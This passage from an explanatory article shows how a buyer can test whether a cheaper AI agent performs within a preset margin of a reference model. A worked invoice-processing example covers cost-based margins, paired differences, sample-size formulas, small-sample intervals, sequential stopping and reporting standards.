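Many comparisons so far could not have shown a match within 5 points unless the fast model happened to score higher, because they had too few tasks or treated the two scores as separate samples. A buyer who tests with their own tasks can avoid both problems. Suppose a company uses an agent to enter suppliers' invoices into its accounts. It pays $1.10 per invoice for the reference model and would pay $0.10 for a fast model. It has 100 past invoices with known correct entries and plans to have each model attempt every invoice five times.

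### Setting the margin from costs

Switching saves $1.00 per invoice. When the agent gets an invoice wrong, an employee spends about 15 minutes finding and correcting the mistake, which costs the company $10. Extra failures use up the whole saving at

break-even loss = saving per task / cost of a failure = $1.00 / $10 = 10 points

Switching at that point would gain the company nothing. It wants to keep at least half of the saving, so it sets the margin at 5 points. If each failure cost $100, perhaps because the company paid the wrong supplier, the same reasoning would give a margin of half a point, which is too small to test with any suite of ordinary size. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for automated decisions, uses 2 points and likewise advises a smaller margin where a wrong action costs much more than a review.

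Researchers often derive the margin from measurement noise instead. *ETA* (2026), a paper on speeding up tool-calling agents, set its margin at the largest difference it found between setups that should not have affected the model's decisions. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) set the margin for one of its measures at about three times the width of that measure's noise interval. This approach keeps a team from treating noise as a real loss, but it doesn't establish how large a loss a buyer can accept. Another drawback is that noisier benchmarks get looser margins.

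Margins from other fields don't transfer either. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) justifies its margin partly by comparison with CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia, which allowed 8 percentage points. The CAP-IT researchers chose that margin for a medical treatment, so it doesn't help set one for invoice tasks.

The company should record its margin, with the date, before the first run. It can also report results at other margins to show how much the verdict depends on that choice. *CoVeR* (2026), which tests a cheaper way for search agents to check their answers, fixed a margin of 2 points before its full run and also reported results for 1 and 1.5. Its widest interval, −1.20 to +0.80 points, passes at 1.5 and 2 but not at 1.

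### What to freeze before the first run

The company next writes down everything that could change a score: the exact version of each model, the harness and its tools, the reasoning setting, the limits on steps, time and money, and the checker. It also decides how to count crashes and timeouts before seeing the results, because someone who decides afterwards can easily favour one model without meaning to.

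The comparison should set the reasoning level explicitly. In the flight-delay study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka sent no reasoning setting, so the hosting service applied each model's default, which was the highest level for both GLM models. If a provider changes a default between two tests, the scores can change even though the buyer's program is the same.

The limits also determine what the test measures. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) advises reporting comparisons at equal cost separately from comparisons with an equal deadline. Employees at the invoice company wait for the entries, so the company uses an equal deadline and gives both models ten minutes per attempt.

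Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the model names and harness versions, but a customer can't stop the provider of a hosted model from changing the build behind a name or sending requests to different machines. The best protection is to run both models in the same period, alternating between them on each invoice, so that a temporary slowdown or a faulty tool affects both. If the company uses several computers, each should run both models.

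### Taking the difference task by task

After the runs, the company averages each model's five attempts at an invoice and subtracts the reference model's average from the fast model's:

| Invoice | Fast model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| … | | | |
| Average of all 100 | 62% | 64% | −0.02 |

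Suppose that the 100 differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error of their average is

0.30 / √100 = 0.03, or 3 points

and the 95% interval is −2 ± 1.96 × 3, which runs from 7.9 points below the reference model to 3.9 above it. The non-inferiority rule requires the lower end to be above −5, so the company has not shown a match. It hasn't shown that the fast model is worse either, because the interval includes zero.

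The sample size is 100 invoices, not 500 attempts. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* followed the same steps on a larger scale. It tested whether the style of a patient's wording changes a model's diagnosis, averaged three repetitions for each of 400 cases, and then bootstrapped the 400 differences.

The company can calculate the differences only if it stores every result with its invoice number. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested whether two setups were equivalent on 5,000 problems, but its stored results for each setup weren't linked by problem, so it had to base its test on three run averages. The paper calls its conclusion "suggestive" and notes that a paired test would have needed no further model calls.

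The same calculation works for cost and time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* credits a method with an "efficiency gain" only if its results are non-inferior and the whole interval for the difference in a resource, such as computing time, is below zero. A seller who claims a model is "as good but faster" should have to pass both tests.

### How many tasks the test needs

With 100 invoices and a standard deviation of 0.30, the company was unlikely to show a match. To pass, the fast model had to score at least 0.9 points *higher* than the reference model. The chance of that was only 38% if the models were equally good, and 17% if the fast model was truly 2 points worse.

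A better plan starts from the chance of passing that the company wants. As in the earlier formula for the number of runs, an 80% chance requires the true difference to lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above −*M*, where *M* is the margin. If *s* is the standard deviation of the task differences and *L* is the fast model's true shortfall, this means that

*M* − *L* = 2.80 × *s* / √*n*

number of tasks *n* = (2.80 × *s* / (*M* − *L*))²

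With *s* = 0.30 and *M* = 0.05, the company needs about 283 invoices if the models are truly equal and about 785 if the fast model is truly 2 points worse. The last column of the next table shows what would happen if the company ignored the pairing and treated the scores as separate samples, assuming each model's per-invoice averages have a standard deviation of 0.40.

| Fast model's true difference | Tasks needed, paired | Tasks needed, unpaired |
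|---|---|---|
| +1 point | 197 | 698 |
| 0 | 283 | 1,005 |
| −1 point | 442 | 1,570 |
| −2 points | 785 | 2,791 |
| −3 points | 1,766 | 6,280 |

Pairing saves 72% of the tasks here because both models tend to fail on the same invoices, with a correlation of 0.72 between their averages. Miller gives the general relation:

variance of the difference = *s*_F² + *s*_R² − 2 × correlation × *s*_F × *s*_R

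where *s*_F and *s*_R are the standard deviations for the fast and reference models. Without any correlation, pairing saves nothing. Miller also works through an example in which a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. The correlation of 0.5 assumed there actually gives 727, so Miller's advice that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions is on the cautious side.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, measured how many questions pairing saves, using 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. At a margin of 2 points, the typical paired test would need 1,855 questions and the typical unpaired test 7,722. The number depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. GPQA needs 749 questions, and the easier MMLU needs 2,164. Models from different companies will probably disagree more often than a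 model and its compressed copy, so a buyer comparing them should expect pairing to save fewer questions.

Singh's numbers are also too low for their stated purpose. They give an 80% chance of passing on one side, but Singh's test requires the interval to stay within the margin on both sides, and two equally good models have only about a 60% chance of that. The numbers fit a one-sided test of whether a model is worse, at the looser 5% error rate Singh uses.

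The company needs an estimate of *s* before it can plan the test, and it can use its first 100 invoices as a pilot. A standard deviation of 0.30 measured on those invoices is compatible with a true one from about 0.26 to 0.35, so the test could need from about 220 to 380 tasks if the models are equal. The company should run the real test on new invoices, because adding invoices to the first 100 until the interval cleared the margin would give the fast model several chances to pass by luck.

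New invoices should also come from many suppliers. Qiu calculated that 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two code repositories are only about as informative as 26 drawn at random. The loss is far larger when tasks are near-copies of one another. Scores on 100 mathematics problems varied by 9.2 points between draws when the problems were made from 10 templates, compared with 2.7 points when they were made from 100. A bootstrap that resamples whole sources can't correct for having too few sources. In Qiu's tests on SWE-bench Verified, its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one.

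### More tasks or more attempts

For *K* attempts by each model, Miller's formula splits the variance of a task difference into two parts:

*s*² = variance of the true differences across tasks + (within-task variance of both models) / *K*

Suppose each model has a within-task variance of 0.09, which the company can estimate from the spread among the five attempts at each invoice. Then 0.18 / 5 = 0.036 of the measured 0.09 comes from inconsistency between attempts, and 0.054 comes from real differences between the models on particular invoices. Unlimited attempts at the same 100 invoices would remove only the first part, so the interval would still extend 4.6 points either way, compared with 5.9 now. Spending the same 500 attempts per model on 500 different invoices would have reduced that to 4.2 points.

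One attempt at each of many tasks is therefore the cheapest design when tasks cost nothing. But somebody usually has to write each task and its checker. In the table, a pair of attempts, one by each model, costs $1.20 and the two models are truly equal:

| Attempts per task | Tasks needed | Cost of the runs | Total if each task costs $50 to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 735 | $882 | $37,632 |
| 2 | 453 | $1,087 | $23,737 |
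| 5 | 283 | $1,698 | $15,848 |
| 10 | 227 | $2,724 | $14,074 |
| 20 | 198 | $4,752 | $14,652 |

The total cost is lowest at

*K* = √( (cost of a task / cost of a pair of attempts) × (within-task variance of both models / variance of the true differences) )

which is √(50 / 1.20 × 0.18 / 0.054), or about 12. The total hardly changes between 10 and 20 attempts, so the company doesn't need to know these quantities precisely. With expensive agents, the answer is very different. If a pair of attempts cost $25, as it would for Navigator n2 and Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, the best number would be two or three.

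### Small suites and scores near 0% or 100%

The formulas so far assume that an average over tasks follows a bell curve. That is reasonable for 283 tasks but not for 20, especially if an agent passes nearly all of them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the usual interval on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap failed in the same way. If an agent passes 20 tasks out of 20, every resample also scores 100%, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

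The alternatives need only a few lines of code:

| Method | 19 of 20 tasks | 20 of 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 85% to 105% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76% to 99% | 84% to 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 75% to 99.9% | 83% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 76% to 99% | 84% to 99.9% |

The *Wilson interval* contains every possible true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, with the standard error calculated from *p* instead of from that score:

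|score − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The *exact interval* uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell curve and is usually a little wider than necessary. The *Bayesian interval* starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After *c* successes in *n* tasks, the success rate follows a Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *n* − *c*) distribution, and the interval covers its middle 95%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

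These three methods apply to a single agent with one attempt per task. For two agents with one attempt each per task, McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which they disagree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with an invented example of 20 tasks. An old and a new method both succeed on seven tasks and both fail on four, while only the new one succeeds on eight and only the old one succeeds on one. If the methods were equally good, each of the nine disagreements would be equally likely to favor either method. A split of 8–1 or more uneven, in either direction, would then occur about 4% of the time, so the new method is significantly better at the 5% level.

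McNemar's test can't show a match, because it tests for a difference, and the difference it detects may be smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, compared models' scores in the two languages. McNemar's test found differences for four of the 12 models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

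To test for a match on a small suite, an evaluator needs an interval for the paired difference. Bowyer and colleagues calculate one by simulation. They draw thousands of possible pairs of success rates, each with a correlation between the two models, and weight each combination by how well it fits the observed results. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted differences. In their tests with few questions, all the non-Bayesian methods gave paired intervals that were too narrow.

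A very small suite provides little evidence of a match, whatever the method. If the fast model and the reference model get the same result on all 30 tasks in a suite, the true share of tasks on which only the reference model succeeds could still be as high as 1 − 0.025^(1/30), or 11.6%. Ruling out a 5-point loss this way takes 72 tasks with no disagreements.

### What the test costs

A buyer who only needs to know the average loss across all tasks can pool the scenarios and use far fewer runs than testing each scenario separately would take. This addresses the most common objection to these comparisons, which is their price. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts a complex run with a frontier model at $5 to $15. At that price, running each of 50 scenarios 100 times to detect a 10-point drop in each one would cost $25,000 to $75,000, more than many teams spend on their agents in a month.

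Costs per run also vary widely. Bhardwaj's own experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about 3 cents each. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran seven models three times on 146 biology tasks. Attempts cost an average of $0.02 to $0.19, so testing one model cost roughly $9 to $82. At the other extreme, 735 pairs of attempts at $25 per pair would cost more than $18,000.

The cost of a test should be weighed against the money at stake. For the invoice company, running 283 tasks with five attempts each costs $1,698, and switching saves $1.00 per invoice before any extra corrections. If the company handles 10,000 invoices a month, the saving covers the runs in about five days. If it handles 300 a year, the test would cost more than five years of savings, and the company would do better to stay with the reference model or try the fast one with an employee checking every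 entry. A company that advertises a match to thousands of customers should be willing to spend a few thousand dollars testing it.

### Stopping early

A test can end early if the results become clear before the last task, but checking repeatedly and stopping at the first favorable result makes a false match more likely. If the fast model is truly worse by the full margin, checking the interval five times as results come in and stopping the first time it passes raises the chance of a false match from 2.5% to about 7%.

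*Group sequential testing* allows several looks at the results by setting a stricter threshold for each one. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses Pocock's method, which keeps that threshold the same at every look. For five equally spaced looks, the interval's multiplier is 2.41 instead of 1.96. The company would have to plan for up to about 350 invoices instead of 283, but it could stop at the first look where the wider interval clears the margin. It could also give up at any time if a match looks unlikely, since giving up can't produce a false match.

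Arviv and colleagues report that stopping once the interval narrowed to ±2.5 points saved 80% of the cost on a leaderboard for models that process images. That leaderboard combines 31 benchmarks and has far more questions than such an interval needs. Most agent suites have too few tasks for an interval that narrow, so stopping early would save much less. Bhardwaj reports that another sequential method needed 78% fewer runs.

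Early stopping has other drawbacks. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026), a paper on online experiments, notes that the guarantees hold only if people act on the stopping rule immediately, and in practice they often wait. Tests that stop when the result looks good also tend to overestimate it, so the final difference needs a correction. The company has to fix the number of looks in advance. It also has to put the invoices in random order, because the early looks might otherwise cover mostly easy ones. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) offers a method for leaderboards that stays valid however often anyone looks, though such methods generally give wider intervals.

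### Running only some of the tasks

Running only part of a benchmark also saves money. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed public results to find how many tasks are needed to reach the same conclusion as the full benchmark about which of two agents scored higher. Up to a quarter of the comparisons could be left undecided. AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks and τ-bench needed 25%, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On the smaller SWE-bench Lite, even 95% wasn't enough.

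A buyer can't use these percentages to decide how far to shrink a test for a match. Huang aims to estimate the result of the full benchmark, which may not predict performance on new tasks. The subset must also represent every group of tasks, because a subset drawn from one repository where the fast model does well could reverse the conclusion.

Choosing informative tasks is more efficient but riskier. *When LLMs get significantly worse* recommends dropping questions on which two versions of a model are unlikely to differ, and cut one benchmark almost in half this way. If the dropped half contained no disagreements, a 5-point loss on the full suite becomes a 10-point loss on the remaining tasks, so an evaluator who keeps a 5-point margin will be twice as strict as intended. A worse error is possible in the other direction, because the fast model may fail on some of the dropped "easy" tasks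 and the test will never reveal it.

*EarlyEval* (2026) keeps all the tasks but stops each attempt partway and predicts whether it would have succeeded, based partly on earlier agents' records. A fast model may work differently from those agents, for example by taking many small steps, so the predictions could be biased for or against it. An evaluator should let a random sample of both models' attempts run to the end and compare the predictions with the results.

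### What a report should state

Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None gave a numerical margin in advance, and none released the individual results for the tasks behind the claim. A report on a fast model should include:

- **Margin:** its size, the costs behind it and the date someone fixed it. The invoice company would write "5 points, half of the break-even loss".
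- **Setup:** the exact model versions, harness, reasoning settings, limits and dates of the runs.
- **Tasks:** how many there are, how many sources they come from, how many attempts each model made, and how the evaluator counted crashes, timeouts and excluded tasks.
- **Result:** both scores, the paired difference, its 95% interval and the verdict. Here that is "62% and 64%, −2.0 points, −7.9 to +3.9, match not shown".
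- **Disagreements:** the number of tasks on which each model did better.
- **Sensitivity:** the score of a known weaker agent on the same tasks.
- **Cost and time:** the average per attempt for each model, including failed attempts.
- **Stopping rule:** the planned number of tasks and every look at the results along the way.
- **Individual results:** a file with the outcome of every attempt, labelled by task.
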